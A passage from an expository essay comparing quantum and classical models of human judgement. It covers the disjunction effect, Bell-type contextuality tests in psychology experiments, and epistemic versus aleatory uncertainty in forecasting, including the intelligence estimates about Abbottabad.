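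Khrennikov defends quantum models of judgement as effective descriptions and does not claim that classical models are impossible. The order effects cannot support a stronger claim. Tull and Ozawa conclude that no set of answers to successive questions could rule out every classical model, and that researchers would need data on paired judgements to do so. Successive questions could still distinguish between particular models. If a pollster asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, with plain yes-no answers and no hint that a change was welcome, the deterministic model predicts that nobody would change their answer about Clinton, while the projective model predicts that some people would.

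## Choosing without knowing the opponent's move

Another experiment often cited against the classical rules varies what people know rather than the order in which they answer. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might receive $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while if only one defects, the defector receives $5 and the other player nothing. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

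Participants played a series of these games, supposedly against a different student each time. In some games they learned the opponent's choice before making their own, which the researchers presented as a bonus for randomly selected players, according to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, report how often participants defected:

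| What participants heard | Games in which they defected (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 97 |
| The opponent had cooperated | 84 |
| Nothing | 63 |

This seems to conflict with the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Similarly, someone who would defect if they knew the opponent's move, whichever move it was, should defect without knowing it.

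The result also seems to break the law of total probability. The opponent must either defect or cooperate, so the defection rate among participants who aren't told the opponent's move should be a weighted average of 97 and 84 per cent. Any such average lies between those two figures, but the observed rate was 63 per cent.

Shafir and Tversky's explanation was that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. They also discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their cooperation could make the opponent cooperate, even though they know it cannot.

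### The two-stage gamble

Tversky and Shafir had found the same pattern with a bet that had an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Participants imagined that they had played once, then decided whether to play again. Most accepted after a win and most accepted after a loss, but most refused if they would learn the first result only after deciding. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect, because the person knows only that they have won *or* lost.

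Later studies have had mixed results. Anton Kühberger and colleagues found no significant effect in any of four experiments in Austria in 2001, including one in which students believed they were risking their own money. The table gives the percentage of participants who accepted the second bet in several studies. Surov, Pilkevich and colleagues compiled most of these figures in *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* (2019).

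| Study | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people each time | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 69 | 57 | 38 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, original stakes | 60 | 47 | 47 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, small real stakes | 68 | 32 | 38 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 64 | 47 | 38 |
| Surov and colleagues | 30 | 24 | 17 |

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated two of the 1992 problems with 890 people online. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The 1992 finding replicated for the problem about paying to learn a result before deciding, but not for the gamble.

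*The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) analysed the choices of 822 online participants and found that the order of the bets mattered. When the bets with an unknown first result came first, participants accepted them *more* often than bets after a known win or loss. When the bets with known results came first, the overall rates were consistent with the law of total probability, although the more cautious participants showed the original effect.

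The Prisoner's Dilemma result has held up better, but not always. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists defection rates for seven games, and only four of them had the lowest rate when players did not know the opponent's move. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play 150 rounds each. The students defected in 80 per cent of rounds after hearing that the opponent had defected, 70 per cent after hearing that the opponent had cooperated, and 64 per cent when they heard nothing. The effect was statistically clear but much smaller than in 1992.

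### An existing move and an unformed expectation

In the experiment, the opponent's move counts as an existing fact, like a patient's blood group, so a participant's uncertainty about it is epistemic. (The students in the 2026 experiment had no real opponents, but they did not know that.) But a participant who has not yet wondered what the opponent will do may have no expectation until a researcher asks for one, just as an unsettled respondent has no opinion on nuclear energy.

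Aerts and colleagues hold that people generally decide in a state of "genuine potentiality", and they count the disjunction effect as violating the law of total probability. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* applies a similar approach to the gamble. It treats "won or lost" as a situation of its own, rather than as a win or a loss that the person doesn't know about, and it includes a dislike of uncertainty in the context that determines the choice.

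### The interference term

In 2006, Busemeyer, Wang and James Townsend compared the effect to the double-slit experiment in physics, as *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) recounts. In the experiment, particles pass through a screen with two slits and hit a detector. At some places on the detector, fewer particles arrive with both slits open than with only one. Physicists call this interference. In the analogy, the opponent's two possible moves are the slits, and telling the participant which move the opponent made is like finding out which slit the particle went through.

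The quantum account adds an interference term to the law of total probability:

P(defect) = 0.97p + 0.84(1 − p) + 2 cos θ √(0.97p × 0.84(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that a participant would say "defect" if asked what they expected the opponent to do. The angle θ, called the phase, cannot be observed directly. At 90 degrees the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the classical law, while larger angles reduce the rate of defection. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* quotes Busemeyer and Peter Bruza's description of this effect. A person who doesn't know the opponent's move has a good reason to defect in either case, but "somehow these two good reasons cancel out to produce no reason at all".

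If p is 0.5, a phase of about 108 degrees gives the observed 63 per cent, but the theory does not require that angle. Researchers usually use the formula to calculate it from a rate they have already measured. Blutner and beim Graben (2014) favour the quantum approach, but warn in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* that such parameters may fit the data without explaining them.

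A more serious problem is that the model cannot also give the right rate of cooperation. Participants cooperated in 3 per cent of games after hearing that the opponent had defected, and in 16 per cent after hearing that the opponent had cooperated. With these figures in place of 0.97 and 0.84, the formula gives at most 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, whatever p and θ are, but participants who were not told the opponent's move cooperated in 37 per cent of games.

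Letting p and θ vary from person to person does not help, since the same limit applies to each person and therefore to the average. The standard quantum model allows a small disjunction effect in this game, but not one as large as Shafir and Tversky found. It could account for their result if learning the opponent's move changed more than the participant's expectations, such as how much they care about the payoffs, but that would add parameters. The model is consistent with the 1992 gamble, in which people refused the second bet 31 per cent of the time after a win and 41 per cent after a loss. Given those rates, it allows up to 72 per cent to refuse when the result is unknown, and 64 per cent did.

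Surov and colleagues tried to use the fitted phase to make a prediction. They calculated it for ten earlier results on the gamble and set aside four whose design differed. The remaining six had an average phase of 107 degrees, with a standard deviation of 7. They then tested 85 students in Saint Petersburg, who accepted the second bet 30 per cent of the time after a win and 24 per cent after a loss. With a phase of 107 degrees, the formula predicts that they would accept 19 per cent of the time when they didn't know the first result, and they accepted 17 per cent of the time. Without a fixed phase, the formula would have allowed any rate from 0.2 to 54 per cent.

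This is a real prediction, but a simpler rule gives the same result. When the two known rates are similar, a phase of 107 degrees means that the unknown rate is about 71 per cent of their average, and 71 per cent of 27 is 19. The test therefore supports a regularity in how much people hold back, which need not involve quantum theory. The phase also cannot be the same in every setting. When the bets with an unknown result came first in Broekaert and colleagues' study, acceptance rose above both known rates, which requires a phase below 90 degrees.

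### Being told something and its being true

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, argue that the usual analysis confuses the opponent's making a move with the participant's learning of it. For participants who aren't told the move, the law takes a weighted average of how often they defect when the opponent has defected and how often they defect when the opponent has cooperated. They cannot react to a move they don't know about, so both rates are 63 per cent, and so is any weighted average of them. The figures of 97 and 84 per cent come from a different probability distribution, in which the researchers disclose the move.

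In their example, which uses the gamble, half the population would accept the second bet only after learning that they had won, and the other half only after learning that they had lost. Perhaps some people bet only with money they have just won, and others only to recover a loss. Then 50 per cent accept after a known win, 50 per cent accept after a known loss, and nobody accepts when the result is unknown. Nobody has violated the sure-thing principle, because nobody would accept the bet in both known cases, even though the acceptance rates look like an extreme disjunction effect.

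The argument shows that the three rates alone cannot break the law of total probability, but it does not make the behaviour rational. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also derive a "disjunction law" that tests the sure-thing principle itself. In the 1992 game, if 97 people in 100 would defect on hearing that the opponent had defected, and 84 on hearing that the opponent had cooperated, then at most 3 + 16 = 19 would fail to defect in at least one case. At least 81 would therefore defect in both cases, and the principle requires them to defect when they hear nothing. Only 63 did, so at least 18 people in 100 violated the principle. The quantum model has the same minimum of 81 per cent, so it cannot reproduce the result.

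This calculation treats the rates as shares of people with fixed preferences. Broekaert and colleagues object to reading single choices that way, because people may choose partly by chance. Someone who defects with probability 0.97 or 0.84 after hearing the opponent's move, depending on the move, and 0.63 after hearing nothing leans towards defection in all three situations. Yet in 30 per cent of cases, that person would defect after hearing either move and cooperate after hearing nothing.

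Smaller effects often pass the test. In Tversky and Shafir's separate groups, the law requires at least 26 per cent to accept the gamble, and 38 per cent did. In the 2026 game, it requires at least 50 per cent to defect, and 64 per cent did. Such totals can still hide violations. When Tversky and Shafir put all three versions of the gamble to the same 98 people, 26 accepted after both a win and a loss but refused when the result was unknown, and 4 did the reverse.

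### Adding people who are unsure

Nasu and Maruyama accept that the law holds automatically if "the opponent defects" refers to the opponent's actual move, but they find this reading uninformative because it doesn't explain how participants decide. Many researchers instead take the phrase to describe what the participant expects. But if everyone expects either defection or cooperation, and those who expect a move behave exactly like those who have been told of it, then everyone in the model is certain of the opponent's move before choosing.

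Nasu and Maruyama drop that assumption. They give each participant a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they expect defection, and sort the participants into groups by that number. Suppose that 10 per cent are certain that the opponent will defect, 10 per cent are certain that the opponent will cooperate, and 80 per cent are unsure. If the unsure participants defect 56 per cent of the time, the law of total probability gives

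0.10 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.63

Nasu and Maruyama prove that three such groups can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. If the two certain groups are small enough, a rate between 0 and 1 in the unsure group can always make up the difference. The model can therefore match every such set of rates that the quantum model produces, as well as the 1992 figures, which the standard quantum model cannot match.

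This flexibility is also the model's weakness. If only 5 per cent were certain of each move, the unsure participants would have to defect 60 per cent of the time instead of 56, and the experiment cannot show which is right. Allowing for unsure participants keeps the results consistent with the law of total probability, but it does not explain why those participants seem to ignore the sure-thing principle. Nearly all participants defect once they know the opponent's move, whichever it is, yet in the model those who are unsure of it defect little more than half the time.

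A participant who has thought about the opponent and considers the two moves equally likely has a definite expectation of 0.5, whereas one who has not thought about it may have no expectation at all. In Nasu and Maruyama's model, every participant has a numerical expectation before being asked, so a researcher's uncertainty about that number is epistemic. In the quantum model, asking "Do you think the opponent will defect?" helps produce the answer. The three rates of defection are compatible with either view.

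### Predictions beyond the three rates

Asking participants what they expect their opponent to do, before they choose, would help distinguish the two models. In the quantum model, answering the question removes the interference, so the overall rate of defection should lie between 84 and 97 per cent. In the classical model, the answer only reports an expectation the participant already has, so the rate should stay at 63 per cent. A rise would count against Nasu and Maruyama's model as it stands, but it would not rule out a classical model in which answering changes the person, such as Tull and Ozawa's.

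The classical model also predicts that participants who are certain of the opponent's move without hearing it should defect as often as those who have heard it, and that all the extra cooperation should come from participants who are unsure. A researcher could wait until after the choice to ask participants what they expected, so that the question doesn't influence the choice, but participants might then adjust their answer to justify what they did.

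Broekaert and colleagues compared models on richer data, with several bet sizes and both orders of presentation. Their quantum model described the main patterns, including the rise in acceptance when the unknown results came first. A matching classical model did not describe these patterns. It assumes that a person is always in one definite state and moves between states by chance. This comparison is better evidence for the quantum approach than a fit to three rates, but it is evidence against only that classical model, and the researchers fitted the quantum model to the results after seeing them.

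Xin and colleagues fitted a classical model to both choices and response times. In the model, a person starts with a leaning towards one option and accumulates evidence until it is strong enough for a decision. Participants who were not told the opponent's move started with about the same leaning towards cooperation as those who were told the opponent had cooperated. But the evidence moved them towards defection more slowly than in either of the other conditions, so they could defect less often than in both. Because the model was fitted separately to each person and condition, it describes which parts of the decision process changed but doesn't explain why not knowing the move should weaken the case for defecting.

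## Paired choices and the strict test for contextuality

Hardly anyone disputes that people's answers depend on context, and a classical model can always allow for it. Ehtibar Dzhafarov of Purdue University and Janne Kujala of the University of Jyväskylä use their theory, Contextuality-by-Default, to ask whether any dependence on context remains beyond its more obvious effects. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) introduces the theory with the question "Do you like chocolate?" Fewer people may say yes if the survey also mentions the dentist. Dzhafarov and Kujala call such a change in the distribution of answers a direct influence, and they reserve "contextuality" for any dependence on context that direct influences cannot explain.

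The theory treats the answers to one question in two contexts as two random variables, quantities whose values vary by chance. Different people answer in each context, so the data cannot show how often the two answers would agree. But one can imagine a population in which everybody has an answer ready for each context. If 60 per cent say they like chocolate in one context and 50 per cent in the other, at least 10 people in every 100 must have different answers ready for the two contexts. This minimum measures the direct influence. The data are contextual in the strict sense if no imagined population could keep changes of answer to the minimum on every question and still reproduce the pairs of answers that people gave.

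### Two questions in two orders

Suppose that half of the respondents say yes to each of two questions, whichever comes first. Everybody gives matching answers in one order and opposite answers in the other. The totals show no direct influence of question order, but a person whose answers match in one order and differ in the other must have changed one of them, so these data are contextual.

The general test follows from the same observation. Let D be the share of people who give different answers to the two questions, and let A and B be the shares who say yes to each. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two orders. D can change only if people change their answer to one question and not to the other, so if the changes stay at their minimum,

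|D₁ − D₂| ≤ |A₁ − A₂| + |B₁ − B₂|

Kujala and Dzhafarov proved that the data are noncontextual exactly when this inequality holds. They count a yes as +1 and a no as −1, which doubles every difference, and report the left side minus the right, so a positive result means contextuality. The example with matching and different answers gives 2, the highest possible value.

Dzhafarov and colleagues apply the test to Gallup's 1996 poll on racial dislike. The figures are percentages.

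| | White people's dislike asked about first | Black people's dislike asked about first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many white people dislike black people | 41.6 | 53.9 | 12.3 |
| Many black people dislike white people | 56.0 | 46.1 | 9.9 |
| Different answers to the two questions | 17.9 | 19.8 | 1.9 |

The result is 2 × (0.019 − 0.123 − 0.099) = −0.406. The pairs require only 2 changed answers per 100 people, and the totals already imply at least 22, so the poll gives no evidence of contextuality.

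The QQ equality guarantees this outcome. If the share of different answers is the same in both orders, the left side of the inequality is zero and cannot exceed the right. The projective model of order effects therefore predicts that the strict test will find no contextuality, so a negative result is not evidence against the model. The result can also be negative when the QQ equality fails. In the poll on Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, the share of different answers changed by 15 points, which violates the equality, but support for the two players changed by 12 and 13 points, and their total of 25 exceeds 15.

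The 2015 review covered 73 pairs of questions, mostly from the Pew surveys. Six pairs had positive results. Five were compatible with the QQ equality, and so with no contextuality. The sixth, at 0.063, was harder to dismiss, because a departure that large from the equality had only a 0.008 probability of arising by chance. Dzhafarov and colleagues set it aside because 73 tests are slightly more likely than not to produce at least one result below 0.01 by chance. That is reasonable, but repeating that survey would have been more convincing.

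The review also covered other kinds of experiments. In one, people judged which surface of an ambiguous staircase drawing was in front, with the drawing tilted at different angles. Another used 23 ambiguous phrases, such as "apple chip", which can mean a snack or a computer part. In a series of laboratory tasks, participants adjusted one figure until it looked like another. None of these data sets showed contextuality, and Dzhafarov and colleagues proposed as a working hypothesis that human behaviour is noncontextual in general.

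### Bell's inequality with four pairs of questions

Most of the experiments that followed copied a design from physics. Suppose there are two questions about one subject, A and A′, and two about another, B and B′. Each respondent answers one question on each subject, which makes four possible pairs. If everyone has a fixed answer to all four questions, a person whose answers match on A and B, on A and B′, and on A′ and B must also give matching answers to A′ and B′. Anyone who gives different answers to that last pair must therefore do so on at least one of the others:

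P(A′ ≠ B′) ≤ P(A ≠ B) + P(A ≠ B′) + P(A′ ≠ B)

Physicists usually write this in another form. Let E be the share of matching answers to a pair minus the share of different ones. Then

S = E(A, B) + E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) − E(A′, B′) ≤ 2

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published this version of Bell's inequality in 1969. The limit is the same whichever term has the minus sign and whichever answer counts as a yes.

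Without the assumption of fixed answers, S could be as high as 4. Quantum mechanics allows it to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. For suitable measurements on two entangled particles, the results differ about 15 per cent of the time for three of the pairs and 85 per cent of the time for the fourth. Given the rates for the first three pairs, the inequality permits at most about 44 per cent for the fourth. In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a related theorem that does not need distant particles. It rules out fixed values that stay the same whatever else the physicist measures.

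The derivation assumes that "yes to A" means the same thing whether B or B′ accompanies it. This requires at least that the same share of people say yes to A in both cases. Physicists call this condition no-signalling, because if it failed, someone who controlled the choice between B and B′ could use that choice to send a message. When the shares change, Dzhafarov and Kujala add up the four changes, double the sum and subtract it from S. The data are contextual only if the remainder is above 2.

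### Animals and wind directions

The Brussels group looked for violations of Bell's inequality in the way people combine concepts. Aerts and colleagues had argued, citing a theorem by Itamar Pitowsky, that a single violation rules out a Kolmogorovian model. In an experiment that Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo published in 2013, 81 people chose an animal and a sound as the best example of "The Animal Acts". The pair of animals to choose from was either horse and bear or tiger and cat, and the pair of sounds was either growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. The results gave an S of 2.42.

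However, the sounds on offer strongly affected the choice of animal. When the sounds were growls and whinnies, 86 per cent chose the tiger over the cat, but only 23 per cent did when they were snorts and meows. The obvious reason is that the second pair included the sound a cat makes. These percentages alone rule out a model in which "tiger" is one fixed event, so the limit of 2 on S no longer follows. After subtracting the direct influences, Dzhafarov and colleagues found that the data fell 3.36 short of contextuality.

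Aerts and Sozzo later asked 85 people to choose two directions as a good example of "two different wind directions". One direction came from an opposite pair such as north and south, and the other from a pair such as north-east and south-west. S was 2.47, and the direct influences were much smaller than in the animal experiment. *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues, 2015) still subtracts 0.71 for them, which leaves 1.76, below the threshold of 2 for contextuality.

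Aerts and Sozzo had anticipated this difficulty. They argued that no direction is special, so a researcher may average each pair of choices with the opposite pair, for example north and north-east with south and south-west. This brings the share of every option to 50 per cent and leaves S unchanged. Dzhafarov and colleagues reply that participants did not treat the directions as equivalent, since 13 per cent chose north and north-east but only 7 per cent chose south and south-west.

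They also show that averaging would hide direct influences in any data. Suppose people have to form a true sentence, and the subjects on offer are "green circle" and "yellow triangle". If the endings are "is green" and "is red", everybody chooses "green circle is green". If the endings are "is triangular" and "is square", everybody chooses "yellow triangle is triangular". When the subjects are "green triangle" and "yellow circle", everybody chooses the green triangle with both pairs of endings. These answers give an S of 4, which is more than quantum mechanics allows, although people have only picked the true sentence. By the strict test, the answers are not contextual, because the change of subject from green circle to yellow triangle is a direct influence of 2.

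In another of the group's replies, which Tull and Ozawa summarise, Aerts holds that equal totals are sufficient but not necessary to show that no signalling occurs, and that physicists should take similar shifts in their own Bell experiments more seriously. The group therefore models each pair of choices as one joint measurement on the whole concept instead of two separate measurements. Such a quantum model can describe the data. But Tull and Ozawa point out that a classical model of joint measurements can do so too, by listing the probabilities of the four combinations for each pair, so no counterpart of Bell's theorem excludes classical models. This reply lets the group defend using a quantum model, but not by arguing that the data require one.

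### The Snow Queen and a two-course meal

Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, reported the first experiment to pass the strict test. They suspected that the correlations between choices in earlier experiments had been too weak to outweigh the direct influences, so they made the correlations as strong as they could. Their 1,799 online respondents read a summary of four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, the Old Finn Woman is kind but not beautiful, and the Troll is evil and not beautiful. Each respondent then chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the choices had to fit the story.

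If Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" all count as a yes, correct answers match in three of the four contexts. They always differ in the fourth, where respondents choose between the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman and between "kind" and "evil". S is therefore 4. To answer correctly in all four contexts, a person must change at least one choice between contexts, so the pairs require at least 100 changes per 100 people. The table shows how many of these changes the totals account for, in percentages of the correct answers.

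| Choice | In one context | In the other | Minimum change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda, not the Troll | 88.7 | 84.1 | 4.6 |
| Snow Queen, not the Old Finn Woman | 83.7 | 62.6 | 21.1 |
| Beautiful, not unattractive | 88.7 | 83.7 | 5.0 |
| Kind, not evil | 84.1 | 37.4 | 46.7 |

The minimum changes add up to 77.4, which leaves 22.6 unexplained, so the result is 2 × 0.226 = 0.452. The highest possible value is again 2. Including the answers of the about 8 per cent of respondents who did not fit the story lowers the result to 0.279, with a 99.99 per cent confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.506.

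Basieva and colleagues followed this with six experiments on 6,192 online participants, who advised a fictional woman called Alice. In one, Alice wanted a two-course meal with one high-calorie course and one low-calorie course. There were three possible courses, each with a high-calorie and a low-calorie option, but each participant saw only two of the courses. No fixed list of three choices can satisfy Alice for every pair of courses, because at least two of the three choices must match. If the choices were fixed, the probabilities of a match for the three pairs would therefore add up to at least 1, but the instructions require each probability to be 0.

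About 35 per cent chose soup over salad and about 65 per cent chose a burger over beans, whichever course came with them. But only 34 per cent chose cake over coffee when the other course was the main one, compared with 65 per cent when the other course was the starter. The totals account for 32 of the 100 changes per 100 people that the pairs require, so the result is 2 × 0.68, or 1.36. Similar experiments on clothes, presents and physical exercises gave 1.44, 1.55 and 1.22, and one on choosing paths for a walk gave 0.76. In the sixth experiment, participants chose figures of similar colour, and the result was −0.98.

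### Do the instructions produce the result?

These experiments told people which combinations to avoid, and the software Basieva and colleagues used rejected them. Cervantes and Dzhafarov considered whether their design had forced the outcome. They showed that changing each percentage in the Snow Queen data by 7 points, with every answer still correct, can lower the result to −0.004. They also calculated that if the popularity of each option were random, about two-thirds of such data sets would be noncontextual. The experiment with coloured figures shows that a negative result can occur in practice.

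The instructions therefore do not guarantee contextuality, but through them the researchers imposed the correlations, whose strength is the surprising part of a Bell experiment in physics. The participants determined only how popular each option was. If they had tossed a coin between the two permitted meals, every option would have had a share of 50 per cent in every context and the result would have been 2, the maximum. Basieva and colleagues acknowledge that an even split between the permitted answers gives the strongest contextuality, and that complete agreement among participants gives none.

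They also describe a classical model that fits the first four experiments exactly. Each participant has a preferred option for each of the three courses. Those whose preferences for the two courses on offer satisfy Alice report them, and the others pick one of the two permitted meals at random. For example, a person who would like soup, a burger and cake has to give up their preference for one of the two courses on offer. If half of such people always gave up their preference for the earlier course and half for the later one, the percentages would be the same, but each participant's advice would be predictable from their preferences and habits. Strict contextuality therefore does not show that chance produced the answers.

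The pairs can reveal changes that don't appear in the totals. With the brusque and friendly interviewers, for instance, 35 people were unsettled, but the direct influence is only the net change of 13. When the pairs of answers require more changes than the totals show, some opposite shifts must have cancelled out, and a researcher can infer this without interviewing anyone twice. In the meal experiment, though, the instructions themselves forced people to change their choices.

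### Dots in two circles

Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2018) used no forbidden combinations in *True contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment*. Three graduate students, one of them Cervantes, looked at two circles on a screen. Each circle contained a dot, either in the centre or four pixels above, below, left or right of it, and the participant had to identify both positions. The shift was so small that everyone made mistakes. Each participant completed at least 20 half-hour sessions of about 380 trials. The position of the dot in one circle affected their judgements about the dot in the other.

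An earlier version with only two possible answers had found no contextuality. With five answers, the theory requires that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, as few people as possible change groups between contexts. Suppose that "up" and "left" each gain 10 percentage points from one context to another, while "down" and "right" each lose 10. The total for "up or down" stays the same, so nobody may enter or leave that group, and anyone who stops saying "down" must switch to "up". But the total for "up or right" also stays the same, so nobody may switch from "down" to "up". No population can satisfy both requirements, and the same contradiction arises whenever at least two answers gain and at least two lose.

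All three participants' data contained such changes. To allow for chance, Cervantes and Dzhafarov drew 100,000 random samples from each participant's responses, and every sample contained the changes too. The method gives no single figure for the size of the effect. It also uses only the totals for one circle at a time and ignores how the answers for the two circles are correlated, which is what a Bell experiment is based on. The finding therefore depends on the requirement that every grouping change as little as possible. Someone who sees no reason for people's answers to meet that requirement can attribute the whole effect to the influence of one dot on judgements about the other.

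### What a decisive experiment would need

Tull and Ozawa set out four conditions for an experiment that would count strongly against classical models of judgement:

- It should be natural to regard each response as two separate decisions made side by side.
- The distribution of answers to one question must not depend on which other question accompanies it.
- S must exceed 2.
- S must not exceed 2.83, since otherwise the standard quantum model would fail too.

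They suggest showing people a video and asking one question about the sound, such as whether it was loud or far away, and one about the picture, such as whether it was red or natural. Ideally, the order of the questions would also not affect the answers. They only call on researchers to look for such data, though a quick reading of their abstract may give the impression that they found it. They expect the condition on unchanged distributions to be the hardest to meet. The animal and wind experiments failed it, and so did the Snow Queen experiment, where the share choosing "kind" fell from 84 to 37 per cent when the characters changed.

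Even data that met all four conditions would exclude only some classical models. They would rule out a mind with two separate parts, each of which answers its own question from information it already had, without knowing the other question, but not a mind that answers one question and then considers both that question and its answer when answering the other. Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical model of this sequential kind exists for any paired data that meet the condition on unchanged distributions, however large S is.

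If data met the conditions, the sequential model would still look contrived, because one question would have to influence the answers to the other without ever changing their overall distribution. Cervantes and Dzhafarov assume that such coincidences do not occur in nature, and they quote Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not malicious. Physicists can support this assumption by placing their detectors so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time, but psychologists have no such safeguard when the same person judges both the sound and the picture.

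## Forecasting a hidden fact and forecasting a vote

In the spring of 2011, American intelligence analysts estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. He either was or was not living there, so their probabilities were epistemic. Forecasting a referendum a month before the vote is different if many voters are undecided. Their votes do not exist yet, and the campaign and the wording of the ballot will help produce them.

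### The compound in Abbottabad

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe the estimates President Barack Obama heard from his advisers that March. The leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the probability as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, deputy director of the CIA, said 60 per cent, and most of the others were at about 80. The lowest figure, which accounts give as 30 or 40 per cent, came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser say he concluded the odds were about 50/50, though *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this reading of his remarks.

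Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a set of estimates like this always implies a single number. Two equally credible estimates of 40 and 80 per cent imply 60 per cent, the same kind of average that Lewis recommended for someone unsure of a chance. If the four figures of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent deserve equal weight, they average 69 per cent. More credible estimates should count for more, and Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the Red Team because it had instructions to be sceptical. Leaving it out altogether raises the average to 78 per cent. They call this method objective but admit that any way of rating experts is subjective, and the decision about whether to include the Red Team changes the average by almost ten points.

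Averaging also assumes that the analysts have seen the same evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts both start with a 5 per cent probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One discovers secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30 per cent, while the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40 per cent. Each would go higher on learning what the other knows, so the average of 35 per cent is too low. If the two discoveries are independent signs of war, the first multiplies the original odds of 1 to 19 by about 8 and the second by about 13, which gives a combined probability of 84 per cent. In the Abbottabad case, Morell said that everyone was looking at the same material and that past experience explained their differences. His own experience included the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes.

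A single probability does not tell a president whether to wait for more intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to add how far their estimate might move, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose that the estimate is 70 per cent. If the analysts have exhausted their sources, it may be equally likely to stand at 60, 70 or 80 in a month's time. But they might instead expect a 35 per cent chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15 per cent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing:

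0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.70

The average of the possible future estimates must equal the present one, since analysts who expect to raise their estimate should raise it now. The probability is 70 per cent in both cases, but waiting is worth much more in the second.

This calculation assumes that further inquiry would reveal where bin Laden was without affecting where he was. But he might have noticed the surveillance and fled, and that risk grew as the weeks passed. Surveillance could not change whether he had been at the compound the day before, but it could make an accurate estimate out of date.

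Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, point out that the raid itself involved another kind of uncertainty. Obama later called bin Laden's presence "a 55/45 situation", but he also worried that the operation might fail through bad luck, as earlier presidents' operations had. If the same troops had carried out the raid many times, it would have succeeded sometimes and failed at other times, whereas bin Laden either was or was not in the compound that night. American forces found and killed him there in early May. That outcome favours the 95 per cent estimate over the others, but one event is not enough to establish which analyst had judged the evidence best.

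### How people judge knowable and random events

Fox and Ülkümen call uncertainty epistemic when the answer seems knowable in principle and aleatory when it seems random, and they stress that many events involve both. Their "epistemic" covers more than ignorance of an existing property, because a future event can also seem knowable.

Even young children seem to make a similar distinction. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through either an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under each door when the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from a bag, but under only one when the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. Adults also treat the two situations differently. Brun and Teigen found that people would rather guess the roll of a die before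 it happens than afterwards, although they know equally little about the result in both cases.

In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) tested whether people give probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent when an event seems knowable. Participants rated events from 1 to 7 by agreeing or disagreeing with up to ten statements. An earlier draft, *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists the statements. Some are about knowledge, such as whether well-informed people would agree on the answer. Others are about chance, such as whether the outcome could be different on a similar occasion, and agreeing with these lowers the rating.

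In the first study, 150 basketball fans estimated a team's chances in each of 28 coming games and rated three of the games on the scale. When a fan rated a game one point more knowable, the estimate was on average 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In the second study, 205 people each answered six of twelve questions on different subjects. The table shows half of the questions.

| Question | Knowability (1 to 7) | Average distance from 50 per cent | Answers of exactly 0 or 100 (per cent) |
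|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Atlantic larger than the Indian Ocean? | 6.35 | 36 | 43 |
| Is Nevada larger than Wyoming? | 6.45 | 29 | 28 |
| Will Detroit have more violent crime per head than Columbus this year? | 4.52 | 31 | 13 |
| Will Portland be warmer than Pittsburgh next 1 June? | 3.21 | 21 | 1 |
| Will Obama beat Mitt Romney in 2012? | 2.95 | 16 | 5 |
| Will Italy beat Germany at football? | 2.40 | 10 | 2 |

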